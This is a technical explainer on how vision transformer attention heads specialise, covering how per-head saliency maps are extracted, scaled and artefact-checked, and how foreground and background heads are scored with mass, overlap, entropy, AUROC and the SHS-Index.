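# Attention heads in vision transformers: how they specialise and how to combine them in saliency maps

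## How a vision transformer produces an attention map for each head

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and uses a computation called attention to pass information between them. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head gives every patch a weight, and anyone with access to the model can display those weights as a head map, a picture that is bright where the weight is large and dark where it is small. A small vision transformer produces 72 head maps for a single image, and a large one produces 384. To avoid inspecting every map, people usually average the heads into one saliency map, which scores each region of the image by its supposed importance to the model.

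Averaging attention maps across heads can hide large differences between them. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, clustered the maps that 144 heads from the later layers of twelve small models produced for video clips of people. They found three groups: 24 heads concentrated on faces, 92 covered whole figures, and 28 attended mainly to the background. Averaging the map of a face head with that of a background head produces a map that resembles neither.

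*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) gives figures that show the same problem. It compares two models of the same design, one of which had extra training terms meant to make its heads focus on different regions. The researchers measured how widely attention was spread using entropy, scaled so that perfectly uniform attention scores 1. The heads of the ordinary model had a mean entropy of 0.88, and those of the other model 0.75. When the researchers averaged the heads before measuring entropy, the two models scored 0.93 and 0.92. Some rise was certain, because the average of several different distributions always has a higher entropy than the mean of their entropies. But the averaged maps alone would have shown almost no difference in spread between two models whose heads behave quite differently.

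### From image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which adapts a network designed for text to images with as few changes as possible. An image of H × W pixels, cut into patches of P × P pixels, yields N = HW/P² patches. In ViT-S/16, a small model with patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 image gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 384 numbers. The model then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. The result is a token, which each layer of the network revises without changing its position in the sequence.

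The model adds one more token at the front, the [CLS] token (short for "class"), which makes 197. It has no patch of its own and starts as the same learned vector for every image. It gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and at the end the classifier reads only this token. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that attention has to carry information between the patches and [CLS], because the training signal enters through [CLS] and the patches are the only input that varies. That makes the attention of the [CLS] token the obvious thing to display.

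The [CLS] token is a convention, however. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried averaging the final patch tokens instead, which worked about as well once they changed the learning rate. A model built this way has no [CLS] token, so its user has to map the attention of some other token.

### What one head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced attention with several heads for machine translation, and vision transformers use it unchanged. Each head has its own three learned matrices. Multiplying a token by them produces three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. In ViT-S/16, with 384 numbers per token and 6 heads per layer, each of these vectors has 384/6 = 64 numbers.

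The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. For the [CLS] token in head *i*, the attention weights are

$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i K_i^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the [CLS] query and $K_i$ stacks the keys of all 197 tokens. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the 197 weights are positive and sum to 1. Suppose the [CLS] query has a dot product of 16 with the key of a patch on a dog's head, and of 0 with the key of a patch of grass. Division by √64 = 8 leaves 2 and 0. Exponentiation turns these into about 7.4 and 1, so the dog patch receives 7.4 times the weight of the grass patch. The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where it has almost no gradient left to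 train on.

The head map leaves out the first of the 197 weights, which is [CLS]'s attention to itself, and arranges the other 196 in the 14 × 14 grid. Yamamoto and colleagues define their maps this way. The 196 weights sum to less than 1, by an amount that differs from head to head. Two maps can therefore look identical after rescaling for display even if one head put most of its attention on the patches and the other kept much of it on [CLS].

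ViT-S/16 has 12 layers of 6 heads each, which gives the 72 [CLS] maps. Every token has a query, so each head fills a 197 × 197 table, and the model computes about 2.8 million attention weights for one image. The 72 maps show only 14,112 of them.

A map's meaning also depends on its layer. In the first layer, the [CLS] token and its query are the same for every image, so only the keys vary. By the twelfth layer, eleven layers of attention have mixed information from other tokens into each patch token. A bright square in a layer-12 map therefore marks a position that [CLS] attends to, but the information there may have come partly from elsewhere in the image.

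### Averaging is the viewer's choice

Each head uses its weights to form a weighted sum of the value vectors, $z_i = a_i V_i$, again 64 numbers long. The layer then places the six results end to end, which restores the length of 384, and multiplies them by one more learned matrix, the output projection $W^O$. If $W^O_i$ is the block of 64 rows in that matrix that meets head *i*, then

$$[z_1, z_2, \dots, z_6]\,W^O = \sum_{i=1}^{6} a_i V_i W^O_i$$

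The model multiplies each head's attention weights by that head's own values $V_i$ and its own block of the output projection $W^O_i$, then adds the results. The attention weights are therefore only part of a head's contribution. The mean of the six attention maps would describe this sum if the product $V_i W^O_i$ were the same for all six heads, but in a trained model the heads have separate weights, and no step of the network computes the mean map.

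Vaswani and colleagues used several heads so that a model could attend to different kinds of information at different positions. They argued that a single head inhibits this because it has to average.

Averaging attention maps across heads began as a way to produce visualisations. For the illustrations in the original vision transformer paper, Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the heads in each layer and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers, a method called attention rollout. A recent textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), defines a saliency map for each head, then averages over the heads to visualise the total relevance of each patch. Averaging is appealing because it needs no tuning or labels, but it gives each of the six heads a weight of one sixth before anyone has measured whether they contribute equally.

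### Three kinds of training

Two vision transformers can have all the dimensions given above in common and still have heads that behave differently, because training determines the heads' matrices. Most of the models whose attention maps people study were trained in one of three ways.

Supervised training uses images that people have labelled with a class. Touvron and colleagues trained DeiT-S, which has the same layout as ViT-S/16, on ImageNet, which contains about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The model turns its final [CLS] token into a probability for each class, and training raises the probability of the correct one. This objective doesn't include the object's location, so the model can learn to use grass to predict "cow" if grass helps.

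Self-supervised training uses no labels. The best-known method for vision transformers is DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021). It uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and cuts two large crops and several small ones from each image. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them. Training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output keeps the two networks from producing the same output for every image. The output still comes from the [CLS] token, although no class is attached to it. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) describes the token's role here as learning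 a representation of the whole image. DINOv2 is a later and larger version of the method.

Image-text training uses captions as its training signal. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained a model called CLIP to match each image with its text. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, which is a vision transformer in several versions. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, giving over a billion combinations. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the others. A caption can mention the setting, the style or any writing in the picture, so representing more than the main object can help the image encoder match images to captions.

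Yamamoto and colleagues trained both supervised and DINO models themselves, with identical architectures and the same ImageNet photographs, so their comparison isolates the effect of the training method fairly well. On scenes where adult viewers fixated on one face, attention in the best heads of the twelve-layer DINO models also peaked on that face, while attention in the best heads of the supervised models was scattered over faces, bodies and other parts of the scene.

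### What a map is supposed to show

People use these maps to answer at least three questions, often without saying which one: what the head attends to, where the object is, and what caused the prediction. The attention weights are enough to answer the first, because attending to a patch just means giving it a large weight. The other two require a standard outside the weights, and each has its own way of scoring a map.

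Localisation is how closely a map matches a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. One common score treats the brightest part of the map as a mask, then divides the area where the mask and the outlined object overlap by the total area they cover. Caron and colleagues computed this score for ViT-S/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects, keeping the patches that held 60% of a map's attention. The best head of the DINO model scored 45.9 out of 100, and the best head of the supervised model scored 27.3, not far above the random baseline of 22.0. These scores are for the best head only, so they are weak evidence of how an average of all six heads would score.

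Nozawa and colleagues scored averaged maps from the last layer of four large public models on 4,276 outlined ImageNet images. A supervised model (DeiT III) scored 38.2, CLIP 47.1, DINOv2 52.4, and DINOv2 with register tokens 53.7. Register tokens are extra learned tokens that store information the model would otherwise store in some background patches. The order agrees with the result for single heads, but the models also differ in training data and some differ in patch size, so the kind of training may not explain the whole gap.

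A background head's map will score badly on localisation even if it records exactly where that head attends, so a low score does not make a map wrong. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object to testing explanations by localisation for a related reason. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a correct explanation should mark the road, but doing so will lower its score when it is compared with the car's bounding box.

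Maps meant to show what caused a model's output are judged by their faithfulness, which is how well they predict the change in output when parts of the image are removed. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues removes pixels in order of importance, as ranked by the map, and a fast fall in the predicted class's probability suggests that the map is faithful. Their insertion test adds pixels in the same order to a blurred version of the image, and a fast rise in that probability suggests the same. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the usual interpretation, that an explanation with a high insertion score and a low deletion score is faithful to the model.

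The scores depend partly on what replaces the missing pixels. The classifier may classify an oval region revealed on a plain canvas as a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image.

Head maps from the [CLS] token are not well suited to this kind of test. The network computes all 72 of them before the classifier scores any class, so for a photograph of a bird and a person, the maps are the same whichever class one wants to explain. RISE, by contrast, produces a separate map for each class. A DINO model doesn't predict named classes, so someone has to train a classifier on top of it before testing what caused a prediction.

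## Extracting and displaying the maps

Extracting a head map from a trained model takes a few lines of code, and most mistakes in those lines still produce a plausible picture. In ViT-S/16, each head's map comes from its 197 × 197 table of attention weights, which has a row for each query and a column for each key.

### From attention weights to a picture

The table of attention weights exists only briefly, between the softmax and the multiplication by the values. The usual way to get it is to attach a hook at that point, a small function that runs during the network's computation and copies the numbers out. This doesn't work in much current code, because the fused attention routines that PyTorch and other libraries use for speed work through the table in small blocks and return only the output vectors. A user can switch the model back to its slower, unfused attention, or copy the queries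 and keys and recompute the softmax from them. Some models normalise the queries and keys, or rotate them to encode position, so the copy has to come after that step. A user can catch most errors by checking that each row sums to 1 and that the weights multiplied by the values match the fused routine's output, apart from rounding.

The [CLS] token normally comes first, so the first row of each table holds the weights it gives to the other tokens. The first column holds the weights that the patches give to [CLS], so using it by mistake produces a different map.

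The next step is to remove the columns that don't belong to patches. A script on GitHub, *evaluate segmentation*, skips one column for ordinary models and two for models with a distillation token, an extra token that some versions of DeiT use to learn from another network. Models with registers have more columns to remove. DINOv2 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so adding [CLS] and four registers makes 261 tokens. The registers usually sit between [CLS] and the patches. Dropping only [CLS] and keeping the next 256 columns puts register weights in the first four cells and shifts every patch by four cells. Registers can receive a lot of attention, so this error may brighten the top left corner of the map.

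One can leave the remaining weights as they are or divide them by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) uses the second option, scoring maps by shares of the patch attention. The choice matters most if one later averages the heads, because without the division, a head that keeps 90% of its attention on patches counts three times as much as one that keeps 30%.

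The 196 weights then go into the 14 × 14 grid row by row. If the image isn't square, swapping height and width shears the map into diagonal streaks. To lay the grid over the photograph, *evaluate segmentation* enlarges it by nearest neighbour, which turns each weight into a flat block of 16 × 16 pixels. Rammohan and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring weights. Blended maps look better but suggest detail that the model never computed, so blocks are more reliable for judging which patch a weight belongs to.

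Many published maps look far sharper than 14 × 14 because they come from larger inputs. Caron and colleagues used 480-pixel images and 8-pixel patches for some of their best-known pictures, which gives a 60 × 60 grid. Such a map shows the model's attention at that resolution, which may differ from its attention at 224 pixels.

### Choosing the query

The [CLS] row is useful for studying what goes into the summary of the whole image, but a patch's row is more direct for studying one region. Caron and colleagues picked reference points in photographs, plotted the last-layer attention of the patch at each point, and found that the maps separated the objects. The drawback is that each head has 196 patch rows, so there are many more maps to examine.

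The third option is to add up a column. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, study image encoders that feed language models, and map the attention that each patch receives:

$$r_h(j) = \sum_i a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

Here $a^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j* in head *h*, and the sum runs over every patch that can attend to *j*. Each query's weights sum to 1, so if the patches are the only tokens, the average patch receives a total of exactly 1, which is a convenient reference level.

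Received attention also works in models without a [CLS] token. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, mapped two such designs, Swin and PVT, by averaging attention over all the queries and then over the heads. The resulting map doesn't show where the attention came from. A patch can be bright because every patch attends to it a little or because its neighbours attend to it a lot. In a photograph that is mostly background, most of the queries are background patches, so a head that looks like a foreground head in its [CLS] map may not look like one in its received-attention map. A caption should therefore state which kind of map it shows.

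### Scaling the brightness

Most plotting software rescales each image so that its smallest value is black and its largest is white. When each head's map is plotted separately, this rescaling hides the difference between a head with sharply focused attention and one with nearly uniform attention.

Suppose head A's weights run from 0.0005 to 0.08 and head B's from 0.0045 to 0.006. Perfectly even attention over 196 patches would give each patch about 0.0051, so head B is close to even. If the maps are scaled separately, both run from black to white, and B looks as selective as A. On a shared scale, B is almost black everywhere, which hides the fact that it attends to all the patches almost equally. Since neither map is adequate alone, a simple remedy is to print each head's largest weight beside its map as a multiple of the even weight, which here is about 16 for A and 1.2 for B.

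Scaling each head's map separately is useful for comparing where heads attend, regardless of how strongly. It fails when one patch has a large share of the weight, because that patch becomes white and the rest of the map goes black. Capping the brightest one or two patches makes the rest visible again but also hides the outlier, so the uncapped map should be shown first.

A mask shows only which patches are kept, without varying their brightness. It keeps a head's highest-weighted patches until they hold a set share of the patch attention, usually 60%, and discards the rest. Head A could reach 60% with as few as eight patches, while B would need at least 100. The size of the mask therefore preserves some of the information that separate scaling loses. But its outline can mislead, because B's mask would have as sharp an edge as A's even where the patches inside have only slightly more weight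 than their neighbours outside.

### DINO's head figures

DINO did much to popularise displaying last-layer heads side by side. Caron and colleagues gave each head of a small model its own colour and laid the colours over photographs. Different heads covered different objects or parts of objects, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. An appendix shows more heads on images drawn at random from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Random images are better evidence than hand-picked examples, but there is still no count of how often heads divide up a scene this way.

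It is unclear which head and which threshold produced the overlap scores reported for DINO's 60% masks (45.9, against 27.3 for supervised training). According to the caption, the pictured masks come from each model's best head, but the paper doesn't specify which head the scores describe. The best head is the most likely reading, since six masks have to yield one number. If so, someone had to use the annotations to choose it, and the score is an upper limit on what a user without annotations could expect. The appendix repeats the same three scores for random, supervised and DINO weights but gives the threshold as 80%, so one of the two percentages is presumably a mistake.

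The gap between DINO and the supervised model is probably real. It also appears with 8-pixel patches, where DINO scored 44.7 and the supervised model 23.7, barely above the 21.8 of random weights. The smaller patches made the pictures sharper but didn't raise the overlap. Three other self-supervised methods, MoCo-v2, SwAV and BYOL, gave similar results to DINO, scoring between 46.3 and 47.8.

### Which model and which layer

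DINO's figures made the last layer of a small model the standard choice. That layer has worked well for small models, but in large ones it is often poor for locating objects.

Rammohan and colleagues averaged the last-layer heads of models from six families and measured how much of the patch attention fell inside the box around the object. One of their two test sets was Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In all five self-supervised families, the smallest model put more attention in the box than the largest. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the share fell from 76.7% in the smallest model to 57.7% in one with about 320 times as many parameters. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, showed no such trend.

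| Family | Smallest model: attention in box | Largest model: attention in box | Largest model: last layer → best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 68.9% | 64.9% | 11 → 9 |
| DINOv2 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 39 → 33 |
| DINOv3 | 76.7% | 57.7% | 39 → 34 |
| iBOT | 69.6% | 55.7% | 23 → 15 |
| MAE | 47.4% | 37.7% | 31 → 18 |
| OpenCLIP | 48.0% | 52.2% | not given |

The shares are for Waterbirds. The researchers found the best layer using bounding boxes on ImageNet photographs. They counted layers from zero, so index 33 in the largest DINOv2 model is the 34th of 40 layers. The same model peaked at block 32 on Waterbirds, so index 33 is only approximate. In the smaller DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the last layer was the best.

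Choosing an earlier layer often helped, but not reliably. The researchers cropped images around the attention peaks, gave the crops to a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the group of images it handled worst. Across five datasets, the chosen layer was not the last one in 60 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 40 of these and fell in 19. The largest MAE model gained more than 20 points on two datasets, while the largest DINOv2 model gained on four and lost about two points on the fifth.

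Part of the decline seems to come from attention moving from the patches to the registers. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the registers' share of [CLS] attention on Waterbirds grew from 41% at block 32 to 55% at the last block, while the patches' share fell from 57% to 40%. Over the same blocks, the proportion of patch attention inside the box dropped by 13 points. The two smallest DINOv2 models showed neither change.

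These figures are for averaged heads, and the largest DINOv2 model has 24 heads per layer while the smallest has 6. A lower share in the box could mean that every head became less precise or that more heads attended to the background, and the box shares alone can't show which happened. Rammohan and colleagues tried other ways of combining the heads, but the results were no better. Anyone looking for foreground heads in a large model should therefore check each head in several late layers before concluding that it has none.

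### Bright patches that are not about the background

A head can look like a background head because the tokens for a few background patches no longer represent the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced this to tokens with an unusually large norm (vector length). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These outliers became distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They tended to appear in uniform areas, where patches were very similar to their neighbours.

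Darcet and colleagues then tested what information the outlier tokens contained. A simple classifier predicted a patch's position from its token with 41.7% accuracy for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for outliers. When the task was to identify the aircraft in a photograph from a single patch token, accuracy was 17.1% for ordinary tokens and 79.1% for outliers. They concluded that the model discards the local content of redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A head that attends to such a patch in the sky is therefore probably using information about the aircraft, so "background head" would be the wrong name for it.

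The outliers appear on a map as isolated, very bright cells scattered over sky, wall or grass, more often near the border than in the middle. Darcet and colleagues found them in every last-layer head they plotted from a large DINOv2 model, though more strongly in some than in others. Bright cells that recur across most heads of a layer may therefore be outliers. The standard check is to plot the norm of each output token, taken before the final normalisation step, on the same grid as the attention map and see whether the bright cells in the two plots coincide.

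That check can miss cases. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the work on more models and found that a patch can dominate the attention map without having an unusual norm, as happened in DINOv2-L, the second-largest version. They also found norm outliers in small models, including small versions of DeiT III and OpenCLIP. Their maps showed no visible norm outliers in DINOv2-B, the second-smallest version, yet when Rammohan and colleagues ran DINOv2-B without registers, its brightest patch began to miss the object from about layer 9. The two findings are consistent if attention can collect on a few patches with normal norms. It is therefore worth listing the most-attended patches, whatever their norms, and checking whether they lie in featureless areas.

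As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues proposed training the model with register tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but they used four, which added less than 2% to the computation. The large outlier norms moved from the patches to the registers. On one standard set of photographs, adding registers improved a method that uses DINOv2's internal features to find objects from 35.3% to 55.4% correct, but made the method slightly worse with OpenCLIP.

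Registers require training a new model, so they don't help someone who has to explain an existing one. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and edits their activations while the model runs, which imitates the effect of registers without retraining. The maps then describe the edited model, so it makes sense to check that its predictions match the original's.

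A cleaner map can still leave out much of the attention. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the last-layer map shows only the 40% of [CLS] attention that goes to patches. It is therefore good practice to report the patches' total share next to any map from a model with registers. Registers reduce the disadvantage of large models but don't remove it. On Waterbirds, the share of patch attention inside the bounding box was 37 percentage points higher in the smallest DINOv2 model than in the largest without registers, and 21 points higher with them.

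### Patterns that stay in one place

Other artefacts depend on a patch's position and have little to do with what it depicts. The general test is to average one head's map over a few hundred varied images, so that the contents blur out and whatever depends on position remains. Nozawa and colleagues plotted these averages for each head and, in one of their models, noticed a single bright patch in the top left corner. That model already had registers, so registers don't prevent every artefact.

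Grids are the easiest of these patterns to recognise. To save computation, some encoders let each patch attend only to patches in its own window, a fixed block of the image. He et al. trained two 32-layer encoders under identical conditions, one with full attention throughout and one with windowed attention in 28 of the layers. Received-attention maps from the windowed model had grid lines along the window borders, and its heads looked much alike. Heads in the full-attention model separated objects from background.

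In a windowed layer, each query's attention weights sum to 1 and all fall inside its own window, so a window of 64 patches receives a total of 64, whatever it contains. A window of empty sky gets as much attention as one filled by a dog. A map of received attention can therefore rank patches within a window but cannot show that a head attends more to one part of the image than to another. Computing the mean received attention in each window shows whether a layer is windowed. If the mean is 1 in every window, the layer is windowed, and the model's few full-attention layers are the ones to inspect.

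Stripes have a different cause. Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm patches in the official DINOv2 model formed vertical bands, which they traced to how the training code resized the position vectors. The bands disappeared when they resized the vectors with smoothing.

Centre bias is harder to spot because the subject of a photograph is usually in the middle. A head that always attends to the middle will therefore look like a foreground head, and one that always attends to the edges will look like a background head. In the ordinary DINOv2 model that Nozawa and colleagues trained, each head's averaged map was concentrated mainly around the centre. That alone doesn't prove that the heads attend to the centre whatever the image shows, since heads that followed centred objects perfectly would produce the same average.

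Results on the Waterbirds dataset show how much centre bias can inflate a map's score. Using features from the largest DINOv2 model, Rammohan and colleagues reached 95.3% accuracy on the worst group with crops chosen by attention. A fixed 128-pixel crop from the middle of each image reached 94.9%. The attention crops were smaller, though, and when each method used a single 64-pixel crop, accuracy was 94.4% with attention and 86.3% with the centre crop.

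To separate the two explanations, the researchers sorted the test images by the bird's distance from the centre, this time using the smallest model. On the 58 most central birds, the central crop gave 93.1% accuracy and the attention crop 91.4%. On the 58 birds farthest from the centre, the central crop fell to 84.5% while the attention crop stayed at 91.4%, so the averaged attention map largely followed the bird. The same sorting can be used to test a single head. If the images have no position annotations, one can shift each image by several patches, fill the gap with a plain colour, and see whether the bright region moves with the object.

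## Measuring whether a head attends to foreground or background

A foreground head consistently gives more attention per patch to the annotated objects than to the rest of the image, and a background head does the reverse. Classifying a head requires scoring it on each image and checking that the scores consistently show more attention per patch to the same region. Researchers use several scores, and two of them can rank the same pair of heads in opposite orders.

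Two invented head maps show how this happens. Each map is a grid of 16 patches, with the object in the middle four (in bold). Each number is the percentage of the head's patch attention that falls on that patch.

$$\text{Head 1}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4&4&20\\4&\mathbf{12}&\mathbf{10}&4\\4&\mathbf{8}&\mathbf{6}&4\\4&4&4&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Head 2}=\begin{pmatrix}5&4&5&4\\4&\mathbf{40}&\mathbf{2}&5\\5&\mathbf{2}&\mathbf{2}&4\\4&5&4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

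Head 1 covers the whole object, but its largest weight is on a single corner patch, which resembles the outlier patches that store information about the whole image. Head 2 puts 40% of its attention on one patch of the object, perhaps an animal's face, and little on the other three.

| Measure | Head 1 | Head 2 | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass on the object | 36% | 46% | 25% |
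| Density score | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of the 60% mask with the object | 0.67 | 0.13 | about 0.21 |
| Entropy (scaled to a maximum of 1) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

### Attention mass and object size

Attention mass, the simplest of these measures, is the share of a head's attention weight that falls inside the object's outline. It is 36% for head 1 and 46% for head 2, so by this measure head 2 attends more to the foreground.

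The share of attention mass on an object is hard to interpret without knowing the object's size. A head with even attention puts 60% of its mass on an object that fills 60% of the image. A head that puts 30% of its mass on an object filling 10% of the image is more selective, since it gives each object patch, on average, almost four times as much attention as each background patch.

The remedy is to divide by area. *Encoded but Unused* (2026), which studies how words attend to image regions inside vision-language models, divides the attention inside and outside the object by the number of image tokens in each region. It then compares the two densities on a scale where uniform attention scores 1/2. A formula with this property is

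$$p = \frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}}$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the mean weights per patch inside and outside the object. Head 1 has densities of 9.0 and 5.3, which give 0.63. Head 2 has 11.5 and 4.5, which give 0.72.

Density is still a mean, so a single large weight can dominate it. If the corner patch in head 1 had the same weight as its neighbours, the head would score 0.69. Head 2's score comes entirely from one patch, because the other three object patches each receive less weight than any background patch.

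The score also depends on how the object is outlined. A bounding box around a bird with spread wings contains a lot of sky, and a box-based score counts attention to that sky as attention to the bird. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) therefore uses segmentation masks, which follow the object's edge, for about 12,500 ImageNet photographs. The Waterbirds shares in the previous section came from boxes, so they may overstate how much attention reached the birds.

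The same comparison works without an outline when the suspect region is known in advance. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for heads that focus on the top left corner of chest X-rays, a bias it attributes to annotations. It divides the mean attention in a 3 × 3 block of corner patches by the mean in the central 6 × 6 block, and classifies a head as spurious if the ratio exceeds 2. The choice of cut-off hardly mattered, because the heads fell into two separate groups with mean ratios of 57.5 and 0.77.

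### Overlap after thresholding

Overlap scores turn the map into a mask, then divide the number of patches the mask shares with the object by the number the two cover together. With the usual 60% rule, head 1's mask has six patches, including all four object patches, so its overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Head 2's mask has its one bright patch, which is on the object, and four background patches, so its overlap is 1/8, or 0.13. Head 1 therefore scores higher by overlap, while head 2 scores higher by mass.

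The threshold rule also affects the score. Nozawa and colleagues keep every patch whose weight is above the map's mean, which is 6.25% in a 16-patch grid. This rule removes the weakest object patch from head 1, lowering its score to 0.60, and removes all but the bright patch from head 2, raising its score to 0.25. Instead of using one cut-off, *Inhibited Self-Attention* raises the threshold in steps from zero to 99% of the map's peak and recomputes the ratio of object to background attention at each step.

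Object size also affects overlap. Keeping a random 60% of the patches gives an overlap of about 0.21 if the object fills a quarter of the image, and about 0.38 if it fills half. A score of 0.38 is therefore about chance level for a close-up portrait that fills half the image, but well above chance for a small, distant bird.

Overlap with the object is a poor measure for finding background heads, because any head that avoids the object scores 0, even one that puts all its attention on a single outlier patch in the sky. Scoring the same mask against the background would help to separate these cases, since a head that attends broadly to the background would cover much more of it than a head that attends to one patch.

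### What entropy leaves out

Entropy needs no annotations, which explains much of its appeal. The usual procedure, which *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) follows, is to drop the weight on the [CLS] token, rescale the patch weights so that they sum to 1, and compute

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \ln a_j$$

for *N* patches with weights $a_j$. The result is 1 for even attention and 0 when all the attention is on one patch.

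The entropy of an attention map does not depend on where the patches are, so a head focused on a lung and a head equally focused on the corner of the X-ray get the same score. A head that spreads its attention evenly over half of a 196-patch image has a normalised entropy of 0.87, whether that half is the object or the background.

Low entropy is not a reliable sign that a head has found the object, because a head that covers a large object has to spread its attention. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) reports high entropy in all six last-layer heads of a DINO model whose attention was mostly on the main object, and suggests that high entropy may be necessary for covering all of it. In the worked example, head 1 covers the object better and has the higher entropy. Entropy is useful for describing how selective a head is once another measure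 has established what the head selects.

### Ranking the patches

He and colleagues use a measure that depends only on the order of the patches. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen object patch has a higher value than a randomly chosen background patch, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_h = \Pr\left(r_h(j^+) > r_h(j^-)\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left(r_h(j^+) = r_h(j^-)\right)$$

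Here $j^+$ is an object patch, $j^-$ is a background patch, and $r_h$ is the attention a patch receives in head *h*. A value near 1 indicates a foreground head, a value near 0 indicates a background head, and 0.5 means the head does not separate object patches from background patches.

The calculation works the same way for a [CLS] map. The example has 4 object patches and 12 background patches, which make 48 pairs. In head 1, each object patch gets more attention than every background patch except the bright corner, so the object patch ranks higher in 44 of the 48 pairs and the AUROC is 0.92. In head 2, the bright object patch gets more attention than all 12 background patches, but the other three object patches get less than any of them, so the AUROC is 12/48, or 0.25. By AUROC, head 2 is a background head, although it puts more total attention on the object than head 1 does.

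Both results are valid, because mass better measures how much attention reaches the object, while AUROC better measures how well the map separates the object from its surroundings. AUROC penalises heads that pick out one part of an object. Even if head 2 gave its three neglected object patches the same weight as the background, its AUROC would be only 0.63.

Because AUROC uses only ranks, its neutral value stays at 0.5 whatever the object's size, and a single outlier has limited influence. For example, head 1 would lose the same four comparisons to its corner patch even if that patch's weight were 90%. But AUROC also ignores how large the differences between weights are, so a head whose weights are almost even can score a perfect 1 if the slightly larger ones all fall on the object. Reporting the density score beside the AUROC exposes such cases.

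The measurement also requires a rule for which patches count as object. He et al. used masks for COCO images, labelled each patch by the region that filled most of it, and left out patches that crossed the object's edge. This removes doubtful labels but may leave few patches for a thin or small object, and an AUROC based on two or three object patches is unreliable.

The attention a patch receives depends heavily on what the background patches attend to, but this may matter less than expected in DINO models. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* found that DINO attended mostly to the main object even when the query was a background patch.

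### The SHS-Index and its blind spot

He and colleagues call the division of heads into foreground and background roles "semantic head specialization", and they summarise it for a whole model in one number, the SHS-Index. Since a background head is as specialised as a foreground head, they first fold the two directions together:

$$\mathrm{SHS}_h = \max(\mathrm{AUROC}_h,\; 1-\mathrm{AUROC}_h)$$

They then average this score over images, layers and heads:

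$$\text{SHS-Index} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{img},\,\ell,\,h}\left[\mathrm{SHS}_h\right]$$

Head 1 contributes 0.92 and head 2 contributes 0.75.

Folding each image's AUROC before averaging hides whether a head keeps the same role across images. A head with an AUROC of 0.6 on half the images and 0.4 on the other half has no stable preference, but folding turns every 0.4 into 0.6, so the head scores 0.6. A head with an AUROC of 0.6 on every image gets the same score.

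Chance variation also raises the index. If a head's AUROC varies from image to image, normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its folded average is 0.58. A head that always attends to the left side of the image would behave roughly like this, because the object is sometimes on the left and sometimes not. This matters because real encoders score only between about 0.58 and 0.65. The index can still help compare models on the same images, but a value of 0.6 doesn't show that any head has a fixed role.

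The repair is to average first and fold afterwards. For head *h* and *n* images,

$$\bar{A}_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \mathrm{AUROC}_h^{(m)}$$

keeps the direction. The head that switches sides now gets 0.5 and the stable head gets 0.6. Taking the larger of $\bar{A}_h$ and $1-\bar{A}_h$ then gives the strength of the preference.

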